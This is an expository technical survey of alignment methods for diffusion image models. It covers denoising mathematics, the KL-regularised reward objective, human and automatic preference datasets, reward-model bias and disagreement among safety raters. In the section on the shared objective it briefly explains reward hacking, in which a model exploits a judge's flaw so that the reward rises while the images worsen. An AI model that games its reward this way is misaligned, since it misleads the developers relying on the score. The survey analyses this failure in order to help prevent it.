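# Alignment methods for diffusion image models: feedback, rewards, distribution shift and safety constraints

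## How diffusion image models work and what it means to align them

A diffusion image model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture, usually one that fits a written prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, DALL-E and Imagen. Developers first train the model to imitate a large collection of captioned images, most of them from the web. Alignment then adjusts the model so that its pictures match what people ask for, like and permit. Researchers borrowed many of the techniques from work on language models. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024, since revised), counted alignment studies of both kinds of model on Google Scholar in January 2026 and found that 93.5% dealt with language models and 6.5% with diffusion models.

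### From noise to picture

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe on which later image models build. Training starts by ruining images on purpose. Take a clean image x₀ and mix it with Gaussian noise ε, an independent random value for every colour value in the image:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The step number t runs from 1 to 1,000, and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so x₁ looks like the original and the last image looks like static. The network receives xₜ and t and estimates ε. Its loss is the squared difference between that estimate and the true noise, averaged over many images and steps.

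Generation reverses this process. The sampler starts with pure noise. In each round, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes a small share of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. After 1,000 rounds, the result is a picture. The fresh noise makes each round a random draw, which matters a good deal for alignment.

A second network turns the text prompt into a list of vectors. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) uses cross-attention layers inside the denoiser, which compare each region of the image with each vector and mix in the relevant ones. The prompt therefore influences every round of denoising. Samplers commonly exaggerate this influence by running the denoiser with and without the prompt and extrapolating to w times the first estimate plus (1 − w) times the second, with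 w at 1 or above.

Rombach and colleagues also moved diffusion from pixels to a compressed version of the image. Most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that nobody can see, but pixel-based models still used computation on it, and the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train. Rombach and colleagues used an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder restores it. Diffusion happens only in the latent. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, whose autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps 16 numbers per cell. This reduces a 1024 × 1024 image from about 3.1 million colour values to about 262,000 numbers. The decoder also limits image quality, because adjusting the denoiser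 cannot bring back detail that the decoder cannot produce.

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a newer variant called flow matching. The mixture of image and noise lies on a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε with t between 0 and 1, and the network learns the velocity ε − x₀, which points from image to noise. The sampler follows this velocity backwards. A straight path can be followed in fewer, larger steps than a curved one. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, explains that the general method includes the standard diffusion path as a special case, and *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 diffusion models for convenience. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulations and found that the plain straight-line version ranked below an older diffusion recipe. It moved ahead only when they trained more often on the middle noise levels.

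### Where imitation falls short

A model trained this way reproduces the loose link between captions and pictures found on the web. Web captions tend to name the main subject and omit the background, the layout and any lettering. Esser and colleagues measured the effect by training two otherwise identical models, one on the original captions and one on an equal mix of original captions and captions written by a vision-language model, a network that describes images in words. On GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions against the prompt, the mix raised the overall score from 43.3% to 49.8%. Success on prompts about position rose from 6.5% to 18.0%, while success on prompts about colour fell slightly.

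Part of the problem lies in the data, and better data helps, but much of the problem remains. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later release, got 98% of single-object prompts right but only 50% of counting prompts and 24% of position prompts.

The loss also doesn't measure whether people like how an image looks. Ho and colleagues found this early on, when they trained one model on a strict bound on likelihood (how probable the model makes real images) and another on the simplified loss described above. The first model did slightly better on likelihood, but its images looked much worse. It scored 13.51 on FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images where lower is better, while the second scored 3.17. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that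 likelihood is not a faithful proxy for visual quality. They add that some goals can't be expressed in a prompt. For example, captions rarely mention an image's file size, so a user can't get a small file by asking for one.

Training a model to imitate its data also doesn't teach it which images are forbidden. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that models may produce explicit or violent images, sometimes without being asked for them, because the training set contained such images, and that they pick up stereotypes the same way. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used detectors to find and remove sexually explicit images before training. Filtering leaves the model fewer such images to learn from but gives it no rule against producing them, and a model that combines concepts well may still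 assemble a prohibited scene from harmless parts.

### Denoising as a chain of decisions

To correct a model with judgements of its pictures, one has to know how a change in the weights alters the chance of each picture. For a finished image that chance has no usable formula, because countless paths through the noise end at the same place. Black and colleagues got round this by treating generation as a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, and so, independently, did Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*. The pieces map across like this:

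- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image.
- The policy, the rule for choosing actions, is the denoiser's probability distribution over that next image.
- The reward is zero at every step except the last, when a judge scores the finished picture.

Each denoising step is an action drawn from a Gaussian whose mean the network computes, so the probability of a single action can be calculated exactly with little compute. Calculating the probability of the final image takes more compute and gives only an approximation.

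The drawback is that the reward comes only once, after dozens of steps or more. If a picture shows three cats when the prompt specified two, developers can't tell from the score which step went wrong. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses it by attaching small trainable inputs to a frozen generator and estimating the expected final reward from a partly denoised latent. Flow matching poses a different problem because its usual sampler is deterministic after the initial noise. There are no choices along the way to reward, so developers who want to train it this way must first add randomness to the sampler.

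### The shared objective

Behind many of the training methods stands one formula. For a prompt c, choose the image distribution p that maximises

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

Here r is the reward, a number for how good image x is for the prompt, and E is the average over images that p produces. The distribution q belongs to the reference model, which is the frozen pretrained model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the trained model's images, and it grows as p moves away from q. The coefficient β sets how strongly that divergence is penalised. Fan and colleagues include the penalty because a model trained on reward alone may overfit to the reward and lose skill that it had at the start. They could not compute the KL divergence between the distributions of final images, for the same reason that they could not compute the probability of a final image. Their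 method instead penalises the sum of the divergences at each denoising step, which they prove is never smaller than the divergence between the final distributions.

The best possible p has a simple form:

p(x | c) = q(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

The optimal distribution gives each image its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant Z(c) that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is optimal because the objective equals β · log Z(c) minus β times the KL divergence of p from this distribution. Only the KL term depends on p, and it reaches its minimum, zero, exactly when p equals this distribution.

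Suppose a prompt allows just two pictures. Image A has reference probability 0.9 and reward 0, and image B has reference probability 0.1 and reward 1. With β = 0.5, A's weight stays at 0.9 and B's becomes 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.74, so B's share after renormalising is about 0.45. With β = 0.1, B's weight is 0.1 · e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 and its share exceeds 0.999. In the first case, the reference model scores 0.10 on the objective. A model that produces only B gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 · ln 10 ≈ 1.15, for a score of about −0.15. The 45% mixture scores about 0.25, higher than either.

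Reward enters the formula only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and values of β from papers with different reward scales are not comparable. Notation also varies. In one of their formulas, Black and colleagues write exp(βr), where a larger β means a stronger push towards high reward. An image with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, so alignment in this sense only reweights what the reference model can already draw, though a small β can make very rare images much more likely. If B scored 1 because of a flaw in the judge, it still dominates at β = 0.1. Researchers use the terms reward overoptimisation and reward hacking for this failure, in which the reward keeps rising while the images get worse by the standard it was meant to measure.

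The formula specifies a target but not how to reach it. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* that adding a reward-based correction to the pretrained model's output at each sampling step can, in principle, reach this target without retraining, for both diffusion and flow matching models.

### Three things called alignment

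Alignment covers prompt fidelity (the picture shows what the prompt describes), appeal (people find it attractive or well made) and safety (it stays within rules about harm). When Esser and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 3 with other models, they asked raters separately which image followed the text more faithfully and which was more pleasing.

The three are worth separating because one can improve while another gets worse. In one *Flow-GRPO* experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval-style prompts without a KL penalty. The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%. On a separate set of prompts, an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, and the score from ImageReward, a network that predicts human ratings, fell from 0.87 to 0.44. Training Stable Diffusion 3 on preference pairs (two images for one prompt, with a label for the preferred one)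 had a smaller mixed effect, raising its overall GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.71 but lowering its score for position from 0.40 to 0.34.

Safety fits less well with the other two, although Lamba and colleagues reasonably define it as a subset of alignment. When someone asks for a forbidden picture, fidelity and safety conflict, because the better the model follows the prompt, the worse the outcome.

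Lamba and colleagues also expect a safely aligned model to refuse or alter prompts for disallowed content. A diffusion model on its own cannot decline in words. It produces a picture for every prompt, and training can at most make that picture harmless. Refusal in the ordinary sense comes from the software around the model, which screens prompts before the model runs and inspects pictures before the user sees them. A company can put good filters around a badly aligned model or offer a well-aligned one with no filters, so testing either the model or the whole service does not measure the safety of the other. The difference matters most when developers publish the weights, as Rombach and colleagues did, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the filters. The only protection left is then what the model learned in training.

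### Four questions about any method

Alignment methods differ in who or what judges the images, what form the judgement takes, how they handle differences between training and use, and whether they treat safety as a hard limit or as one more preference. *Flow-GRPO* is a convenient example.

Its main experiment uses an object detector instead of human judges. The detector finds the objects in each finished image, and fixed rules convert its detections into one number. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes gets 0.75 if the prompt specified four. For colour and position, an image gets part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest only if the colour or position is also right.

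Liu and colleagues trained the model online, which means that the detector scored fresh pictures from the current model rather than a fixed set collected beforehand. A KL penalty held the model near its reference, and with that penalty the GenEval score still reached 95% and the quality rating stayed at 4.01. To save time, they used 10 denoising steps per picture in training and the usual 40 in testing, and saw no loss of quality. The training prompts came from GenEval's own scripts, so the 95% is partly a result of practice on the same kind of prompt. They therefore also tested the model on objects and counts that were not in its training. After training on 60 kinds of object, its score on 20 others rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on counts of two to four, its accuracy on five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48, though more than half of those pictures were still wrong.

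The objective contains only a reward and a KL penalty. It has no cost, meaning a separate measure of how harmful an image is, and so no limit on that cost. A violent image would therefore get the full reward if it had the right number of objects in the right places.

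## Where the feedback comes from

The source of feedback is the person or system that judges an image. The judgement may be a rating, a ranking or a choice between two images, and one source can supply several of these forms. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had the same annotators rate each image from 1 to 7 and then rank all the images for a prompt. Different sources can also supply the same form of feedback. A preference pair may record a user's click, a contractor's opinion, or only that a researcher deliberately damaged one of the two images.

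### Paid annotators

Xu and colleagues took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts people had typed into Stable Diffusion and the images it produced. An algorithm picked 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images. A data-labelling company supplied the annotators, who first had to pass a test of how well they agreed with the researchers and with one another. Inspectors checked every annotation and gave invalid ones to someone else to redo.

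The annotators also had written rules for conflicts between criteria. In most cases, they had to rank a realistic and harmless image above one that matched the prompt better. The human preferences in the dataset therefore partly reflect the researchers' rules. Even with these rules, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with one another on 71.2%.

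The Human Preference Dataset (HPD) has grown through three versions. For the second, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, employed 57 contractors without special training in art. In the training set, one person ranked four images for each prompt. A ranking of four images contains six pairs, so 107,515 rankings became 645,090 choices, and one careless ranking can add several wrong labels at once. Ten people ranked each group in a smaller test set, which brings the total to 798,090 choices over 433,760 images. (The paper's abstract says 433,760 pairs, but the group sizes add up to that many images.)

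Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to rewrite the prompts as plain sentences. Users often pad their prompts with style words; 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts mention the website ArtStation, and about 15% name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Annotators found the rewritten prompts easier to follow, and a filter rated fewer of them as unsafe for work. The drawback is that the annotators judged images against sentences that no user had written.

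Agreement depended heavily on which generators made the two images. It was 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, which are close in quality, and 93.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE. Human labels therefore probably get noisier as generators improve and become more alike.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest version, HPDv3, which adds images from later generators such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, as well as 57,759 high-quality photographs. The second version already included some photographs, but Ma and colleagues considered them too poor to serve as an upper standard for generated images. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. To qualify, each annotator had to match professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

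Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with very high agreement. The paper gives the threshold as 95% in one place and 90% in another. Average agreement was 76.5%, so the threshold probably removed many pairs. This filtering leaves cleaner labels but discards the pairs with the most information about how tastes differ.

### Users choosing for themselves

An annotator judging images for someone else's prompt doesn't know what its writer had in mind. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem with a web app in which people judged images for their own prompts. The user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again, until they changed the prompt.

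To find out how much the writer's knowledge matters, Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers to act as expert annotators and predict the users' choices. These annotators scored 68.0% on a measure that gives half a point when only the prediction or only the true label is a tie. Guessing scores 56.8%, and PickScore, a reward model the team trained on the users' choices, scored 70.5%. The team calls PickScore's performance superhuman, but they compared it with outsiders who didn't know what the users wanted.

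Volunteers are harder to control than employees. Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord login and banned people who generated sexual content, ran several copies of the app at once or clicked implausibly fast. They acknowledge that some sexual images and prompts remain. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Volunteers also repeat prompts, and Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times.

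The main human datasets compare as follows.

| Dataset | Size | Who judged | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts | Hired annotators | Applicants with low agreement, invalid annotations |
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | 583,747 training choices for 37,523 prompts | 4,375 app users | Banned users, prompts with listed sexual phrases |
| HPDv2 | 798,090 choices over 433,760 images | 57 contractors, 7 of them checkers | Style words and contradictions in prompts |
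| HPDv3 | 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images | Hired annotators, Midjourney users | Annotated pairs with too little agreement |

A second version of Pick-a-Pic is now the usual choice for preference training. *FestDPO* (2026) puts it at 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts.

Some judgements are a by-product of ordinary use. The image service Midjourney generates four images for a prompt, and users pick the one they want. HPDv3 includes 331,955 Midjourney images labelled with these picks. Likes on a gallery site are even easier to collect but harder to interpret, because the person who clicks has usually not seen any alternative for the same prompt, and an image that few people see gets few likes however good it is.

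### Photographs and captions instead of labels

When both images in a pair are flawed, the label shows only which one people disliked less. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried using real photographs as the preferred examples, with no human comparisons. They selected the more colourful professional photographs from HPDv3. A saliency detector found the most eye-catching region in each, and an old inpainting model redrew that region, usually badly. The original photograph and its redrawn copy form a preference pair.

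Training first moved the model towards the photographs and away from its own output, then applied Diffusion-DPO, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 512 such pairs raised the average PickScore from 22.42 to 22.80, compared with 22.70 for Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs. An automatic measure of perceptual quality rose from 4.09 to 4.26, whereas the human-labelled pairs lowered it to 3.96. In a small study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, people also preferred the model trained on photographs.

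Human choices still entered the process, because Chen and colleagues kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScore, which reflects the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. The most striking gain, from 10.03 to 12.77, was on HPSv3, a reward model trained on the dataset that supplied the photographs. The results support using far fewer labels, but they don't show that a method can work without human preferences.

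The team also tried popular AI-generated images from Civitai, a site where people share models and pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, these beat the photographs on all six automatic measures, with an HPSv3 score of 8.67 against 7.33. This is decent evidence that engagement on a gallery site contains usable information about preference, but much weaker evidence that popular AI images are better examples than photographs, because several of the scoring models were trained on choices between AI images.

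In *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) keep the image fixed and vary the caption. A language model edits the original caption to make it wrong, for example by changing "inside" to "outside" or three trees to five. Training then favours the original caption over the edited one. The feedback comes from the person or system that wrote the original caption, so it reflects what the image shows and only indirectly whether anyone likes it. The team reports higher preference scores than with the same training methods on human-labelled image pairs. However, they first train the model in the ordinary way on a million captioned images, which may account for part of the gain.

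### Detectors, text readers and vision-language models

Object detectors and text readers can check facts about an image. *Flow-GRPO* uses a detector to reward images with the right objects, counts, colours and positions. It also uses a text reader to read the lettering in an image, then counts the edits needed to match the requested text. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the requested text, with a minimum of zero. If the requested word is OPEN and the image has OPFN, the reward is 0.75. These checks take little compute and are consistent, but an ugly image with the correct word gets the full reward.

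A vision-language model can handle questions that no detector covers. VQAScore, for instance, is the probability such a model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. The score also reflects associations the model has learned. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested VQAScore on matched sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. Images of White people ranked highest for flattering descriptions and much lower for unflattering ones.

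### A signal from the generator itself

A generator can also supply its own reward. One method, SOLACE, adds noise to a finished image and measures how accurately the generator estimates that noise. Smaller errors give a higher reward, on the assumption that the generator estimates the noise best when the image fits the prompt.

*CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that this reward mostly measures simplicity, because a flat background is easy to denoise whatever the prompt. Among images for the same prompt, the reward had a correlation of −0.75 with visual complexity, measured by compressed file size. On GenEval prompts, it ranked a correct image above an incorrect one only 48% of the time.

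CANDOR compares two errors on the same noisy image:

D = log MSE(∅) − log MSE(c)

MSE(c) is the mean squared error of the noise estimate with the prompt, and MSE(∅) is the error with an empty prompt. Suppose a detailed image has errors of 0.36 with the prompt and 0.40 without it, and a plain image has errors of 0.099 and 0.100. SOLACE would reward the plain image because its error is smaller. D is about 0.105 for the detailed image and 0.010 for the plain one, because the prompt reduces the error much more for the detailed image.

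This signal ranked the better image higher in 60% of pairs on GenEval prompts and 63% on text-rendering prompts, compared with 50% by chance. Lee and colleagues then used it as the only reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared the result with public *Flow-GRPO* versions of the same model, each trained with a different judge.

| Judge used in training | GenEval | Text rendering | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
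|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.69 | 0.63 | 5.38 | 22.37 | 0.91 |
| Object detector | 0.94 | 0.71 | 5.33 | 22.53 | 1.12 |
| Text reader | 0.70 | 0.92 | 5.31 | 22.45 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 5.91 | 23.47 | 1.31 |
| CANDOR | 0.71 | 0.70 | 5.45 | 22.56 | 1.09 |

The detector and the text reader each produced a large gain on its own test and slightly lowered the aesthetic score. PickScore did best on all three measures of appeal but gave a much smaller gain on GenEval than the detector did. CANDOR's gains are modest but appear in every column, and it needed no labels. All of its training prompts were about lettering, so some of the text-rendering gain comes from practice on similar prompts. When the team trained with the SOLACE reward under the same settings, the GenEval score fell to 0.47 and the images became simpler.

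The CANDOR experiments cover only one base model. If the generator has learned the wrong meaning of a word, a reward derived from that generator will contain the same error. Lee and colleagues also warn that because CANDOR rewards fidelity to the prompt, it can strengthen harmful content when a prompt requests it.

### Human choices through a machine

PickScore is hard to classify as either human or machine feedback. Its training data are human choices, but once developers use it as a reward, nobody looks at the images it scores. A long training run may run it millions of times, increasingly on images unlike any that users judged.

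PickScore is a network trained on people's choices, so its judgements contain errors from both the people and the network. Some errors come from the raters' shared tastes, their prejudices and the prompts they happened to choose. Others arise because the network fits their choices imperfectly or has to extrapolate to new kinds of image. A better network won't remove a bias that the raters share, and more raters won't help much if the network misjudges images that none of them saw. Independent slips by individual raters also tend to cancel out over many choices, whereas the network repeats its mistake at every query.

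Object detectors are also trained on human labels, but the people who made those labels marked what was in a picture and where, and didn't have to judge which picture was better. Knowing what question people answered, and about which images, is therefore more informative than knowing whether people took part.

Demographic bias is an example of how these errors combine. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the random starting noise of three fast image generators to raise a reward model's score, without changing the generators' weights. When the reward model was PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexualised rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and by 7 for male subjects. In another test, the prompts didn't specify race and the starting image showed a person who was not White. After optimisation, the person appeared White in 89.2% of cases with HPS, 76.1%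 with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, which matches images to text and was not trained on preferences.

HPS and PickScore both began as versions of CLIP. CLIP's result suggests that some of the bias existed before any human compared two generated images. HPS's much higher figure suggests that preference training increased the bias, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

The researchers also scored unaltered images of matched faces. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for prompts such as "dishonest", so the pattern can't simply reflect flattering associations. For occupations, the gap between scores for men and women tended to follow the job's gender balance in the United States. A reward like this measures quality but also favours images that look typical.

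The results below have two limits. The experiment shows the direction in which each reward pushes an image, but not how large the shift would be after training a generator's weights on that reward. The researchers also used CLIP, one of the models under test, to classify the race and gender of the people in the images.

### When the judges disagree

The choice of annotators matters more for some judgments than for others. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that, in ratings of quality, bias from individual annotators was not severe. Some annotators were consistently stricter than others, but correcting for each person's average reduced the spread.

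Judgements of harm vary more. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DIVE from 1,000 prompt–image pairs, taken from a public challenge in which people tried to get harmful pictures out of image models. The 637 raters were spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rated about 50 pairs on how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them.

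Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, partly because Rastogi and colleagues favoured pairs on which trained safety raters had already disagreed. HPDv3's designers instead trained on pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way.

Scores differed modestly between groups. A woman gave a higher score than a man with probability 0.55, and a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The youngest and oldest age groups barely differed, with a probability of 0.503. The differences were clearer when traits were combined. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, whereas the ratio was 1.12 for all Black raters and 1.04 for all raters of that age.

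Even modest differences between rater groups can change whether an image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, a typical size for a safety evaluation. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels made up only of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels drawn from everyone else passed. Existing safety checks, by trained safety raters and two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also missed many biased images that the DIVE raters considered harmful, but did better on explicit ones. The safety raters were applying guidelines rather than giving their own reactions, so some of their misses may come from faults in the guidelines.

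### What a single average leaves out

Most reward models give each image one score for a given prompt, regardless of who is viewing it. Suppose 60% of users prefer a watercolour for some prompt and 40% prefer a photograph. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices in the usual way scores the watercolour higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the reference model produces both equally often and β is 0.1, the shared objective from the previous section makes the watercolour e^4.05 ≈ 58 times as likely as the photograph. About 98% of the images are then watercolours, even though 40% of users prefer photographs.

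Pooled choices also leave out how strongly people feel. If most people find one image slightly prettier than another and a few find it degrading, it still wins the vote. This matters most for safety, because the people an image harms may be a small part of any panel.

Personalised methods keep each user's feedback separate. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits an individual reward to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices, and holds back 50 pairs from each user to test the predictions. This suits heavy users, since someone who has made only ten choices provides little data to fit. *Instant Preference Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needs only one image that the user likes. A vision-language model describes the image's style, mood, theme and visual elements in keywords, which the system uses to expand the prompt and steer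 the generator without extra training. Its weakness is that it has to guess why the user liked the image, so someone who chose a picture for its colours may get more pictures of its subject.

Personalisation makes sense for appeal, because the user is the one who has to like the result. It doesn't settle disagreements about harm, because a user may be happy with a demeaning picture they requested, and that user's reward doesn't include feedback from the people it demeans.

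### What feedback costs

Raters for DIVE each received $22.50 for about 50 images, or roughly 45 cents per rating. Each image had more than 30 ratings, so rating one image cost about $14 before recruitment fees. Careful human judgement at that price is affordable for testing a finished model, but not for scoring every image in a training run.

One response is to choose the images for judgement more carefully. In *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) work in rounds. The current generator produces a batch of images and the judge scores them. The researchers then fit a reward estimate to all the scores so far and estimate how wrong it might be at each point. They train the generator to maximise the sum of the two estimates, with separate KL penalties for moving away from the pretrained model and from the previous round's model. The next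 batch therefore contains images that seem good or whose reward is still uncertain. The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model discourages unnatural-looking images, which would waste judgements.

Their guarantee limits how far the total reward over all rounds can fall short of a good alternative model's. It assumes that, with high probability, the uncertainty estimate covers the error in the reward estimate for every image the pretrained model can produce. This can be proved for simple linear reward models, but neural networks require approximations, such as the spread between several networks trained on resampled data. The guarantee also assumes one true reward, which the judge reports with random noise. DIVE's raters don't fit this assumption, because some of their disagreement is between groups and wouldn't average out. In the image experiment, an automatic aesthetics predictor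 stood in for the expensive judge, so the saving in human labour has not yet been shown.

The other response is to replace people with software. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight GPUs, and each score then takes a single pass through a modest network. CANDOR needs no labels, but it runs the generator's network 80 times per image, testing eight noise samples at each of five noise levels, with and without the prompt. Generating the image takes about 20 runs.

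Using a model instead of human raters is cheaper, but it can make judgements of harm much less accurate. Rastogi and colleagues gave a small vision-language model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the same instructions as the human raters. The rank correlation between its ratings and theirs was about 0.02, close to zero. Telling the model which demographic group to represent raised the correlation to about 0.23, and adding examples of human ratings did not improve it further. Larger models may well do better.

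## How a judgement becomes a score

A click, a ranking or a detector's output has to be converted into a number before it can change a model's weights, and this conversion loses some information about the image. The amount lost depends on the form of the reward, which has four properties.

A reward can be a scalar (one number) or several numbers, such as one for fidelity and one for appeal. It is differentiable if software can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower it. Developers can compute the reward once for the finished image, at every denoising step, or separately for each region. A network can learn the reward from examples, or a programmer can write it as a rule.

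| Form | Numbers produced | Differentiable | What it scores | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | One | Yes | Finished image | Learned from comparisons |
| Detector with rules | One, built from several checks | No | Finished image | Written rules applied to a detector's output |
| Judge's probability of "yes" | One | Yes, with access to the judge's weights | Finished image | Read from a vision-language model |
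| Checklist | One per question, usually averaged | Only if it uses probabilities | Finished image | Questions derived from the prompt |
| Step-wise score | One per denoising step | Yes | Partly denoised latent | Learned from comparisons |

Scores for regions of an image are less common, though Lamba and colleagues' safety method, Focus-N-Fix, trains a generator to change only the problematic regions.

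Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four people waving" and the generator produces an attractive, well-lit picture of three people waving, one of whom has six fingers on one hand. Each form of reward treats this picture differently.

### Scores from comparisons

Most preference scores come from the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every image has a hidden worth and that people choose between two images in proportion to their worths. If the worth of an image is exp(r), then

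P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1, so the model predicts that people prefer the first image about 73% of the time.

A network learns these scores from people's preferences. It takes the prompt and an image and outputs r, and training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l) over many preference pairs, where w is the winner and l the loser. If two images score 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose the first and 1.31 when they chose the second. The strength of the correction equals 1 minus the probability the network gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.27 for the first choice and 0.73 for the second. Labels that the network gave a low probability therefore change it most, including those from careless clicks.

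The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own, and the loss doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable. For full rankings, the survey by Liu and colleagues gives an extension called the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best image from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on.

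The model also assumes that a single scale explains everyone's choices. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real groups can break this rule even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three images A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three images the same score and predicts that each image in a pair will be chosen half the time.

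Random carelessness, by contrast, shrinks the gap between scores. If a fifth of the labels in the 73% example were coin tosses, the first image would win only 68% of the time, and the fitted gap would fall from 1 to 0.78. The formula also has no outcome for ties. Developers can drop them or count each as half a win for both images, which pulls the two scores together. Both methods treat a tie between two good images the same as a tie between two bad ones.

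In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry model on about five million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare images from anonymous models. They first filtered out careless voters and poor prompts. During training, they randomly altered the images' brightness, contrast and saturation so that the score would depend less on these surface features. More votes gave a more useful reward. When the reward model had learned from 10,000 votes, the generator trained with it beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons by an AI judge, rising to 60.7% with 100,000 votes and 64.2% with the full set.

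A preference score might put the picture of three people above a dull picture of four people with normal hands. The missing person and the extra finger lower the score only to the extent that voters noticed such faults and the network learned to detect them, and good lighting can offset the reduction. The score alone doesn't show whether voters overlooked the faults, the network failed to detect them, or the lighting outweighed them.

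Preference scores are especially weak at judging whether an image matches the exact meaning of a prompt. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) tested several on Winoground, where each item has two images and two captions to match. PickScore got 6.8% of the items fully right and HPSv2 got 4.0%, compared with 85.5% for people and 16.7% for guessing.

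### Scores from rules

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks an image against its prompt's requirements, using a detector that outlines each object it finds. For counting, it keeps only detections with a confidence above 0.9, because a lower threshold produced too many spurious objects. For position, it compares the objects' centres and requires a minimum distance between them. For colour, it crops each object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose among 11 colour names.

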